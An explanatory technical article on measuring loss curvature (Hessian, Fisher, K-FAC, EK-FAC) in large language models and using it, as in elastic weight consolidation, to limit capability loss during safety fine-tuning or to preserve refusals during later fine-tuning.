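# Using loss curvature to decide which parameters safety fine-tuning may change

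## What curvature measures and why safety training might use it

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train the model by changing its weights in small steps that lower the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts badly on a chosen body of data. After a long first round of training on general text (pretraining), most models go through further rounds on smaller, more specific data (fine-tuning). Safety fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or otherwise behave more safely.

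Each training step follows the gradient, which gives how fast the loss changes as each weight moves. The gradient of a safety loss contains no information about what else a weight does. If moving a weight makes refusals more likely, training moves it, even if the model's ability to do arithmetic depends on the old value. The result is a collateral effect, an unintended change in behaviour. Curvature methods try to limit such effects by measuring how sharply some other loss rises when the weights move, then steering training away from the movements that raise it most.

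### The alignment tax

The alignment tax, sometimes called the safety tax, is the general ability a model loses through safety or preference training. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured it in *When Safety Routing Breaks* by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model with eight billion weights, on about 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The model's attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts it answers instead of refusing, fell from 6.2% to zero. Its score fell from 68.64 to 63.08 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 82.15 to 72.47 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Its score on BoolQ, a reading test, rose by a point. The same fine-tuning lowered the scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model of similar size, by only half a point on MMLU and about three points on ARC-Easy.

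Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as a difference in scores:

$$\text{tax} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{before}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{after}})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\Phi$ for the result on some suite of general tests. For the Llama model above, averaged over the three tests, the tax is about 4.7 points. The choice of suite matters a good deal. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for safety in two stages, its score on the StrongReject safety test rose from 44.83 to 95.53 and MMLU slipped by little more than a point. But IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions, dropped from 64.33 to 51.94. Anyone who looked only at MMLU would have concluded that the training was nearly free.

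The tax also depends on how developers train the model. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, started from a seven-billion-weight reasoning model that averaged 65.50 on maths, coding and knowledge tests. Reinforcement learning with a single safety reward lowered the average to 61.75. Their method lowered it only to 64.82, with better safety scores. It projects out the part of each safety gradient that opposes a gradient for reasoning, but it also mixes in reasoning data and uses finer-grained rewards, so the improvement can't be attributed to the projection alone.

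Interference between gradients is one source of the alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues list others, including poor data curation, a badly specified objective and badly calibrated refusals. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, traced part of the tax to the training examples. They grouped pairs of better and worse answers by how strongly the original model already favoured one of the two. Training on the group with the weakest preference lowered average capability by 0.08 points, while training on the fourth group lowered it by 0.84. Curvature methods generally take the data and the safety objective as given, so they don't address these other causes.

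### The quadratic approximation

Suppose a developer wants to preserve some behaviour and has a loss $L$ that measures it, such as prediction error on general text. Training changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + \Delta$. A Taylor expansion, the standard way to approximate a smooth function near a known point, gives

$$L(\theta + \Delta) \approx L(\theta) + g^\top \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta .$$

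Here $g$ is the gradient of $L$ at the starting point. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope itself changes in every direction. At a minimum of $L$ the gradient is zero, the middle term vanishes, and the damage is roughly

$$L(\theta + \Delta) - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta .$$

This is the quadratic approximation, and most methods in this field rely on some version of it. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the right-hand side as half the squared length of the weight change times the curvature along its direction. Two updates of the same length can therefore do very different amounts of damage.

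If a model has two weights, and the loss has curvature 100 along the first and 1 along the second, a step of 0.1 in the first weight raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 \times 0.1^2 = 0.5$. The same step in the second raises it by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 \times 0.1^2 = 0.005$, a hundred times less. The second weight would have to move by 1.0 to raise the loss by 0.5. If the safety loss falls about equally fast along both, it makes sense to make most of the change in the second weight.

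Real Hessians are rarely this simple, because the effect of changing one weight usually depends on how the others change. Suppose each weight has curvature 50.5 and the off-diagonal entry is 49.5. The two weights now look equally important, since changing either alone by 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.25. But the curvature is 100 if both weights increase by equal amounts, and 1 if one increases and the other decreases by the same amount. These two directions are the eigenvectors of the Hessian, and the curvatures along them are its eigenvalues. A method that scores weights one at a time would miss the low-curvature direction, but one that works with combinations of weights could find it.

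Large networks seem to have many low-curvature directions, along which the measured loss barely rises. *Towards Efficient LLMs Annealing with Principled Sample Selection* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 Medium, which has several hundred million weights, 34 directions accounted for 94.5% of the spectral energy, a measure of total curvature. The hope behind the approach is that fine-tuning can avoid a few high-curvature directions and still have a vast number left for learning something new, but the useful safety updates may not lie in the remaining directions.

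### When the first-order term does not vanish

The formula without the gradient term assumes that the model is at a minimum of the loss in question. Watts and colleagues argue that long pretraining makes the gradient small enough to ignore. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful in *CrispEdit*, because developers usually stop training a language model before it converges and the data used to measure capability is only a proxy for the pretraining data. The assumption is even harder to justify for a chat model, since instruction tuning has already moved its parameters away from where pretraining left them.

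Even a small gradient can matter, because the gradient term shrinks in proportion to the step size, while the quadratic term shrinks with its square. In the first two-weight example, a leftover slope of 0.05 along the flat direction adds 0.005 to the loss for a step of 0.1. The curvature adds the same amount at that step size, but less than the slope for shorter steps.

Some direct evidence suggests that large models are not at a minimum on ordinary text. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) estimated the Hessian's eigenvalues for OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights, using a standard set of Wikipedia text, and found very large negative ones. A negative eigenvalue marks a direction along which the loss bends downwards, which cannot happen at a minimum. For a change in that direction, the quadratic formula gives a negative "damage".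 Granziol and Juarev call the result only indicative because they do not know what data OpenAI trained on.

### KL divergence and the Fisher matrix

One way round the problem is to change what $L$ measures. Instead of scoring the model against correct answers, one can measure how far its outputs have moved from those of the original model. The usual yardstick is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which for an original distribution $p$ and a new one $q$ is

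$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)} .$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. If a model refuses a request with probability 0.9 before an update and 0.8 after, and we count only refusing and complying as outcomes, the divergence is about 0.037.

The original model has zero divergence from itself, and no model can have less, so the original weights are a minimum by construction. The algebra shows what the curvature there must be. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives output $y$ to prompt $x$, and expand $\log \pi_{\theta+\Delta}$ in $\Delta$. The first-order term contains the average gradient of the log-probability, with outputs drawn from the model itself, and that average is exactly zero because the probabilities must always sum to one. What remains is

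$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\theta+\Delta}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F \Delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\top\right],$$

averaged over the prompts of interest. $F$ is the Fisher matrix. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) sets out its two equivalent forms, the average outer product of log-probability gradients shown here and the negative average Hessian of the log-probability. The second form makes the link to curvature plain: as *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) puts it, the Hessian of the KL divergence is exactly the Fisher matrix. Unlike an ordinary Hessian, it never has negative eigenvalues.

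Ikram and colleagues reach the same result in a different way. They keep the ordinary loss but subtract the part that is linear in the model's outputs. This gives a quadratic form in the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that also never gives negative curvature. For a language model with the usual cross-entropy loss (the negative log-probability of the correct next token), that matrix equals the Fisher matrix. For a model with eight billion weights, either matrix would have about $6 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so practical methods need compressed versions such as K-FAC, which stores each layer's curvature as the product of two small matrices.

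Using KL divergence removes the need for a minimum, but it measures change rather than harm, so correcting a wrong answer from the original model also increases it. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, assume that the starting model is already optimal for every safety skill, which makes lost safety and KL divergence coincide. They describe this assumption as an idealisation. Guo and colleagues define the safety loss as divergence from the aligned model, which needs no such assumption but treats that model's faults as behaviour to preserve. If the aligned model answers 6% of harmful prompts, this definition would protect those answers along with its refusals.

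Both formulas are also accurate only for small weight changes. The error in the quadratic form grows roughly with the cube of the change's size, and Watts and colleagues note that low curvature gives no guarantee about changes too large for the quadratic to approximate. Whether the changes made in real fine-tuning are small enough has to be measured.

### Two different things to protect

Safety researchers use the same mathematics for two purposes that are easy to confuse. The purposes differ in the reference set, which is the data researchers measure curvature on to represent the behaviour they want to keep.

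The first use is to protect a model's abilities during safety fine-tuning. The developer measures the curvature of a capability loss on a reference set of general text, maths, code or whatever else the model should still be good at. Ikram and colleagues state the general problem as lowering a new loss while keeping the change in capability loss below a small tolerance. Their new loss comes from editing facts into a model, so their experiments apply to safety fine-tuning only by analogy. This use succeeds if the model learns to refuse and can still do everything else.

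In the second use, someone fine-tunes the model again after safety training, perhaps to tutor students in maths. The reference set now consists of harmful prompts paired with refusals, and the curvature is that of a safety loss. Even harmless training data can undo refusals, so the aim is for the model to learn the new task while still refusing harmful prompts.

A good result for one use is weak evidence for the other, because the two losses may be sharp in different directions or to different degrees. Guo and colleagues compared them in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using the empirical Fisher, an approximation that takes less computation and uses the dataset's answers instead of sampled ones. The sharpest direction in each block of weights accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals but 27% for science questions. A projection designed to protect science knowledge could still let the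 update move along the directions that refusals depend on.

### Ways of using curvature

The most common way to restrict an update without measuring curvature is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix and trains a small pair of matrices whose product is added to it. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a pair of rank 32 has about 262,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. This limits how many independent directions the update can use, but not which ones, and the evidence conflicts on whether that is enough. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports safety on a par with full fine-tuning and reasoning close to the original model's. But when Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in two stages, its IFEval score fell to 29.39 with LoRA, compared with 51.94 with full fine-tuning.

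Curvature methods choose the directions by measurement. Some, such as elastic weight consolidation (EWC), penalise moving each weight in proportion to its Fisher value. Others, such as the method of Ikram and colleagues, remove the part of each update that lies along high-curvature directions. A third group selects individual weights to train or freeze. A pruning experiment cited by Springer and colleagues gives this idea some support, because deleting 3% of a model's weights was enough to make its safety collapse. Influence functions instead invert the curvature matrix to estimate how far the trained weights would shift if a training example were added, removed or reweighted. In the first two-weight example, the same small push on the loss would move the sharp weight a hundredth as far as the flat one.

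## Estimating curvature in a large language model

The feed-forward layers of Llama-3-8B use weight matrices of 4,096 by 14,336, or about 59 million weights each. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the loss's curvature, has an entry for every pair of weights. For one weight matrix, that is about 3.4 quadrillion entries, which would take up nearly 14 petabytes at four bytes each. The model has 96 such weight matrices, and a full Hessian would also include entries for pairs of weights in different matrices.

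Measuring curvature along a single chosen direction is much easier, because the software that computes gradients can also multiply a curvature matrix by a vector without building the matrix, using about as much compute as a few gradient computations. But a projection method must identify which of 59 million directions are flat, and an influence function requires the inverse of the matrix multiplied by a gradient. A solver can approximate that result through repeated matrix-vector products, but Grosse and colleagues (2023) note in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that accurate results often take thousands of them, and the work starts again for each new gradient. Most methods therefore store a simplified matrix. K-FAC, for example, describes the 59-million-weight layer with about 222 million numbers.

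### The Gauss-Newton matrix

A language model turns its weights and a piece of text into a vector of scores $z$, one for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss $\ell$ then compares the scores with the correct token. Applying the chain rule twice splits the Hessian into two parts:

$$H = \mathbb{E}\left[J^\top H_z J\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k}\,\nabla^2_\theta z_k\right].$$

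$J$ contains the derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights, and $H_z$ the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. The first part is the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$. The second part comes from the curvature of the scores as the weights change, and it can be negative. Dropping it means treating the scores as linear in the weights. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) calls $G$ a natural surrogate when inverting a curvature matrix, because its curvature is never negative in any direction.

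*Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) uses the two-variable Rosenbrock function to show how much the part that the Gauss-Newton approximation drops can matter. In its simplest form, the function is $(1-x_1)^2 + (x_2 - x_1^2)^2$. At $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 2$, its second derivative in $x_1$ is −6, while the Gauss-Newton value is 2. The gap, $4(x_1^2 - x_2)$, is zero when the second bracket is zero, as it would be for a perfect fit. For a language model, the dropped part averages to zero wherever the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies of the next token, and it matters most where the model is badly calibrated.

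Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix eliminates negative curvature, but the matrix is just as large. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) reports both problems in a vision-language model with about 600 million dimensions. With the raw Hessian, the solver repeatedly encountered negative curvature and stopped early. Using the Gauss-Newton matrix fixed this, but computing the inverse was still impractical.

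### True and empirical Fisher

Because the Gauss-Newton matrix of a language model equals its Fisher matrix, first derivatives are enough to estimate it. The estimate averages outer products of gradients over $N$ inputs, with $M$ sampled outputs for each:

$$\hat F = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \hat g_{nm}\,\hat g_{nm}^\top, \qquad \hat g_{nm} = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\hat y_{nm} \mid x_n), \quad \hat y_{nm} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_n).$$

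The developer feeds the language model real text from the reference set and samples a token at each position from the model's predictions. An ordinary backward pass then computes the gradient as if the sampled tokens were the correct ones. The sampled tokens are never fed back in as input, so the inputs and labels don't match. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that this looks odd but explain that it is the right way to estimate the Gauss-Newton matrix. They also sum the loss over tokens instead of averaging it, because the Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices are equal only under that convention. Sampling makes the estimate noisy but leaves it unbiased. Avoiding the noise would require a separate gradient for every possible token, and Llama-3's vocabulary has more than 100,000.

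The empirical Fisher skips the sampling and uses the answers in the dataset:

$$F_{\text{emp}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_n g_n^\top, \qquad g_n = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_n \mid x_n).$$

The empirical Fisher averages over the responses in the dataset instead of the model's own output distribution, which can give a very different result. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests with probability 0.9, and its only weight is the log-odds of refusing. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.1 for a refusal and −0.9 for an answer, so the Fisher value is $0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.09$. If the reference set contains only refusals, the empirical value is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. For a worse model that refuses with probability 0.1, the Fisher value is still 0.09, but the empirical value is 0.81. The curvature is the same in both models, yet the empirical Fisher differs by a factor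 of 81 because it also depends on how badly the model fits the labels. The two versions agree when refusals and answers occur in the dataset as often as the model predicts, which is rarely true of a reference set containing only refusals.

Skipping the sampling can save little time. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, trained a small image classifier with and without sampling, and total training time was 817 seconds either way. Skipping it saves more time when the alternative is sampling whole answers, because the model must generate them. Sampling whole answers also measures curvature on text the model writes rather than on the text in the reference set.

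Both versions become unreliable when built from too few gradients. A matrix made from 32 outer products can capture curvature in at most 32 directions, and its estimate for every other direction is zero. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* built an empirical Fisher from 32 examples, and inverting it left the direction of the test gradient almost unchanged, with an alignment score of 0.987. The solver had worked properly, but those examples covered almost none of the relevant directions.

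### The diagonal

The cheapest way to shrink the Fisher matrix is to keep only its diagonal:

$$F_{ii} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right].$$

This takes one number per weight, 59 million for the layer above, and discards every interaction between weights, so it misses flat directions that combine several of them. Take the matrix

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.99 \\ 0.99 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

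and two possible updates, (1, 1) and (1, −1). Under the quadratic approximation, the diagonal gives a cost of $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1) = 1$ for both. With the off-diagonal entries included, the first costs $\tfrac{1}{2}(2 + 1.98) = 1.99$ and the second $\tfrac{1}{2}(2 - 1.98) = 0.01$. This kind of structure arises whenever two weights in a layer read from inputs that usually rise and fall together. Raising one weight and lowering the other then leaves the output nearly the same.

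Computing the Fisher diagonal is more awkward than the formula suggests, because each example's gradient must be squared before averaging. Standard training software returns only the combined gradient of a batch, so the simple implementation processes one example at a time. In van de Ven's experiment, where each task had only two possible labels, training took 627 seconds without computing the Fisher, 817 seconds when computing it with one label per example, and 972 seconds with both labels.

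Squaring the average gradient of a whole batch is faster than squaring each example's gradient, but it is correct only when the mean gradient $\mu$ is zero. For a batch of $B$ examples with average gradient $\bar g$, the expected value of $B\bar g^2$ is $\operatorname{Var}(g) + B\mu^2$, whereas the diagonal should be $\operatorname{Var}(g) + \mu^2$. The two agree if the outputs are sampled from the model, because $\mu$ is then zero. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) uses this shortcut, sampling one response per prompt and multiplying the squared batch gradient by the batch size. With labels from a dataset, $\mu$ is usually not zero. For a variance of 1, a mean of 0.1 and a batch of 256, the shortcut gives 3.56 instead of 1.01. Van de Ven found that popular continual-learning libraries square batch gradients with dataset labels, which affects how strong an EWC penalty a developer has to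 set.

### K-FAC for one linear layer

K-FAC keeps much of what the diagonal loses. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, introduced it to speed up training. The derivation starts from a layer that takes an input vector $a$ and computes $s = Wa$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the log-probability of a sampled output with respect to $s$. A small increase in the weight $W_{ij}$ raises $s_i$ by $a_j$ times as much, so

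$$\frac{\partial \log \pi}{\partial W_{ij}} = g_i a_j .$$

The Fisher entry for the pair of weights $W_{ij}$ and $W_{kl}$ is the average product of their gradients. K-FAC splits that average in two:

$$\mathbb{E}[g_i a_j\, g_k a_l] \approx \mathbb{E}[g_i g_k]\;\mathbb{E}[a_j a_l].$$

Collecting the terms for all pairs gives

$$F_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \quad S = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top].$$

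The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry $A_{jl}$ with the matrix $A_{jl}S$. $A$ shows which inputs tend to be active together, and $S$ shows which outputs tend to affect the prediction together. For a layer with 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs, $A$ has about 206 million entries and $S$ about 17 million. One pass over the reference set is enough to estimate both. Martens and Grosse point out that storage does not grow with the amount of data. Unlike a short list of gradients, the result is not limited to a few directions.

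The split is exact if the inputs to the layer are statistically independent of the gradients at its output. They generally aren't, since both depend on the same text. Suppose the input to a weight is 2 on half of all tokens and 0 on the rest, and so is the gradient at its output. K-FAC multiplies their mean squares, which gives a curvature of $2 \times 2 = 4$ regardless of which tokens each is non-zero on. The true value is 8 if they are non-zero on the same tokens, and 0 if they are never non-zero on the same token. *Eigenvalue Corrected Noisy Natural Gradient* (2018) cites a proof that the approximation is exact for deep networks made only of linear layers, but language models have non-linear functions between their layers.

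K-FAC also sets all curvature between different layers to zero, leaving only one block per weight matrix along the diagonal. Yusupov, Cherniuk and Frolov (2026), in *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation*, estimated some of the missing entries in four language models with 350 million to seven billion weights, and found substantial curvature linking attention and feed-forward layers. Their estimator covers several layers at once with a sum of Kronecker products, $\sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, U_i \otimes V_i$, and replaces the diagonal of the result with the exact one. For a fixed number of terms $r$, memory grows in proportion to the number of weights. They tested the fit on a network of about 8,000 weights, small enough to compute the Hessian. With 16 terms, the estimate accounted for 42% of the Hessian, or 30% without the exact diagonal. The estimator recovers cross-layer terms, but it is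 built on the empirical Fisher and so keeps the weaknesses of using dataset labels. It also assumes the model is near a minimum.

The factors also make it easy to find the sharp and flat directions. If $V$ is a weight change with the same shape as $W$, multiplying it by $A \otimes S$ gives $SVA$. Take an eigenvector $u$ of $A$ with eigenvalue $\alpha$, an eigenvector $v$ of $S$ with eigenvalue $\sigma$, and the weight change $V = vu^\top$. Then

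$$S\,(vu^\top)\,A = (Sv)(Au)^\top = \sigma\alpha\; vu^\top .$$

So $vu^\top$ is an eigenvector of the whole block, and its eigenvalue is the product of the corresponding eigenvalues of $A$ and $S$. If $A$ has eigenvalues 10 and 0.1 and $S$ has 2 and 0.5, the four curvatures are 20, 5, 0.2 and 0.05. A direction is flat if it reads from an input pattern that rarely occurs or writes to an output pattern that hardly affects the prediction. In the large layer, 18,432 eigenvalues of the factors determine all 59 million curvatures.

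Inversion becomes manageable for the same reason. Applying the inverse of $A \otimes S$ to a gradient matrix $V$ gives $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$, so only the two factors need inverting. The number of operations needed to invert a matrix grows roughly with the cube of its width, so inverting the factors takes about $3 \times 10^{12}$ operations for the large layer, compared with $2 \times 10^{23}$ for the full block. Ikram and colleagues used Wikipedia text to compute factors for five feed-forward matrices of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then reused those factors for later edits.

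### Correcting the eigenvalues

K-FAC's eigenvalues have to be products of the factors' eigenvalues, and the true curvature along those directions need not be. George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, proposed eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, or EK-FAC. It keeps K-FAC's directions and measures the curvature along each one again. If $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ hold the eigenvectors of the two factors, the estimate is

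$$F_{\text{layer}} \approx (Q_A \otimes Q_S)\,\Lambda\,(Q_A \otimes Q_S)^\top, \qquad \Lambda_{ii} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left((Q_A \otimes Q_S)^\top \hat g\right)_i^2\right],$$

where $\hat g$ is the layer's sampled gradient written as one long vector. This is the diagonal method again, but in rotated coordinates where the interactions are weaker. George and colleagues proved that the total squared error over all entries is never larger than K-FAC's. They also warn that a closer approximation of the matrix does not guarantee a better result after inversion.

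The correction helps with text because the gradient for a sequence is a sum over its tokens, and the derivation above handled only one token. The curvature of the sum is $T$ times that of a single token if the contributions of $T$ tokens are independent with zero mean, but $T^2$ times if they are identical. Assuming independence could therefore understate a curvature by a factor of up to 512 for a sequence of 512 tokens. Grosse and colleagues suggest that token contributions are much more strongly correlated along directions tied to a text's topic than along those tied to grammar, so no single rescaling would correct them all. They fit $A$ and $S$ as if tokens were independent, then compute $\Lambda$ from the full summed gradients. This makes the curvature estimate along each chosen direction unbiased, but it still omits interactions between those directions.

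EK-FAC needs an extra pass over the data and has to store 59 million corrected eigenvalues for the large layer. With the eigenvectors, the total is 281 million numbers, 4.8 times as many as in the weight matrix. For a square matrix, the ratio is 3. Grosse and colleagues applied the method only to feed-forward weights, treating attention weights as fixed, and split the blocks further in their largest models.

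The extra pass may not always be worthwhile. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) used both methods to rank training sentences by their influence on small GPT-2-style models. The rankings correlated at 0.97 or higher, and the team used plain K-FAC for its main experiments.

### Random projection of gradients

Random projection compresses the gradients before any curvature estimate. Multiplying a gradient by a random matrix $\Phi$ with only $k$ rows gives a sketch of $k$ numbers, and a classical result (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma) says that inner products between sketches stay close to those between the original gradients. The curvature estimate is then a small $k \times k$ matrix:

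$$\tilde g_n = \Phi g_n, \qquad \tilde F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \tilde g_n \tilde g_n^\top .$$

Even $\Phi$ can be too large to store. A dense $\Phi$ that reduces the 59-million-weight layer to 4,096 numbers would need 240 billion entries. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a smaller alternative that shrinks each side of the gradient matrix $G$ separately, computing $\Phi_L G \Phi_R^\top$ with two small matrices of random +1s and −1s. With 64 rows each, the two matrices have about 1.2 million entries in total.

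Every training example still needs its own gradient, but the computer can store the sketch and reuse it for any number of comparisons. The sketch does not identify individual weights, because many different weight changes share the same sketch. It can therefore help decide which training examples resemble each other, but not which weights to freeze. There are several options for $\tilde F$. Using the identity matrix removes the curvature correction and leaves a plain comparison of gradients. The formula above with dataset labels is a compressed empirical Fisher. Sindlinger and colleagues also tested K-FAC factors combined with the projection, which targets the true Fisher but requires more computation.

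### Reusing the optimiser's averages

Training with Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, already produces something like a Fisher diagonal. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients:

$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1 - \beta_2)\,\bar g_t^{\,2},$$

where $\bar g_t$ is the average gradient of batch $t$ and $\beta_2$ is a number just below one. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, asked whether $v_t$ could replace a separately computed diagonal. It differs in several ways. Adam squares the batch average instead of averaging the squares, which changes the scale by roughly the batch size and adds the error from a non-zero mean described earlier. Part of the average comes from older weights, and the labels come from the training data, so at best $v_t$ resembles an empirical Fisher. (The paper itself calls the empirical diagonal simply "the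 Fisher", a common habit in this literature.)

Li and colleagues replaced the computed Fisher diagonal with the saved averages in six settings, including model merging, pruning and EWC, using image classifiers and language models much smaller than today's. The saved averages usually performed about as well as the computed diagonal, though slightly worse for pruning and better in one merging test. They always outperformed a baseline without Fisher values. Computing the diagonal took between 2.5 seconds and more than 14 hours, while loading the saved averages took less than a second.

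The scale of the curvature estimates matters when a method uses their values and not just their order. On a series of image tasks, EWC reached 75.96% accuracy with the computed diagonal and 75.30% with rescaled Adam averages, but only 61.53% without rescaling. Lowering $\beta_2$ from 0.999 to 0.95, which shortens the average from about a thousand steps to about twenty, reduced accuracy to 72.80%.

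For safety fine-tuning, the choice of data is probably a bigger limitation. Adam's averages reflect the data the model was last trained on, so a developer who wants to protect mathematical ability can't get the relevant curvature from an optimiser that has just processed chat transcripts. Developers who release a model's weights also rarely release the optimiser's state.

### Damping the inverse

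Multiplying a gradient by the inverse of the curvature matrix divides its component along each eigenvector by the curvature in that direction. This is impossible if the curvature in any direction is zero, and unstable if it is very low. For the two-weight matrix above, the eigenvalue along (1, −1) is 0.01, so the inverse multiplies a gradient in that direction by 100. If sampling noise raised the off-diagonal entry by about half a percent, from 0.99 to 0.995, the eigenvalue would fall to 0.005 and the multiplier would double to 200.

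Damping adds a small positive number $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue of $G$, so $(G + \lambda I)^{-1}$ replaces $G^{-1}$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the two multipliers become 9.1 and 9.5, while the multiplier along (1, 1) falls only from 0.50 to 0.48. Adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ on the size of the weight change gives the same formula. However, damping gives nearly the same multiplier to all directions with curvature well below $\lambda$, and a very large $\lambda$ removes the curvature information.

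Damping is simple with EK-FAC because it stores every eigenvalue, so $\lambda$ can be added directly to each. When Sindlinger and colleagues merged K-FAC with random projection, they had to damp the two factors separately. The combined eigenvalue is $(\alpha + \lambda_A)(\sigma + \lambda_S)$, which adds more damping in some directions than in others.

Solvers that build up the inverse through repeated products can introduce unintended damping. Starting from zero with step size $\eta$, such a solver multiplies a component with curvature $\sigma$ by $\left(1 - (1 - \eta\sigma)^k\right)/\sigma$ after $k$ steps. For $\sigma = 0.0001$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the correct multiplier is 10,000, but after a thousand steps the solver's multiplier is only about 100. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as implicit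 damping that is strongest in low-curvature directions. EK-FAC gives an answer without iterating, but extra computation cannot remove the error from its independence assumptions. The paper's method uses EK-FAC to rescale each step of the solver, which reduces the number of steps from thousands to hundreds.

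## Elastic weight consolidation: penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to each weight in proportion to its Fisher value. It needs only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix and doesn't require inverting the matrix. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced EWC in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* so that one network could learn several tasks in turn without forgetting the earlier ones.

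### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

Suppose a network has learned from old data $D_A$ and now trains on new data $D_B$. Ideally it would end up with the weights that are most probable given both. If the two datasets are independent given the weights, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) + \text{const}.$$

The first term on the right is the new training loss with its sign reversed. The second is the posterior distribution from the old task, which contains all the information the old data provide about the weights, so a developer who could write it down would no longer need those data.

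Nobody can do that for a large neural network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which replaces a distribution with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature there. They assume that the old training ended at the peak, $\theta^*$, and use the Fisher diagonal as the curvature. With $N_A$ old examples, and ignoring any prior over the weights before the old task,

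$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A) \approx \text{const} - \frac{N_A}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2 .$$

Substituting this into Bayes' rule, reversing the signs and dividing by the number of new examples $N_B$ gives the EWC loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2 ,$$

where $L_B$ is the average loss on the new data. Taken literally, the derivation sets $\lambda$ to $N_A/N_B$, which is 1 for two datasets of equal size. In practice developers tune it by trial and error, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues used 400 for a series of Atari games. The derivation explains the shape of the penalty better than its strength.

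Apart from the factor $\lambda$, the penalty is the quadratic approximation with a diagonal matrix, so it misses flat directions that combine several weights. The same sum also approximates the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs, so EWC does not have to assume that the old training ended at a peak.

### Training with the penalty

A developer who wants to keep a model's mathematical ability during safety fine-tuning would proceed as follows:

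1. Save a copy of the current weights, $\theta^*$.
2. Estimate the Fisher diagonal, $F_i$ for every weight, on a reference set of maths problems.
3. Train on the safety data, adding $\lambda F_i(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)$ to each weight's gradient at every step. This extra term is zero at the start and grows as the weight moves away.
4. Test both refusals and maths, and repeat the training with a different $\lambda$ if either has suffered too much.

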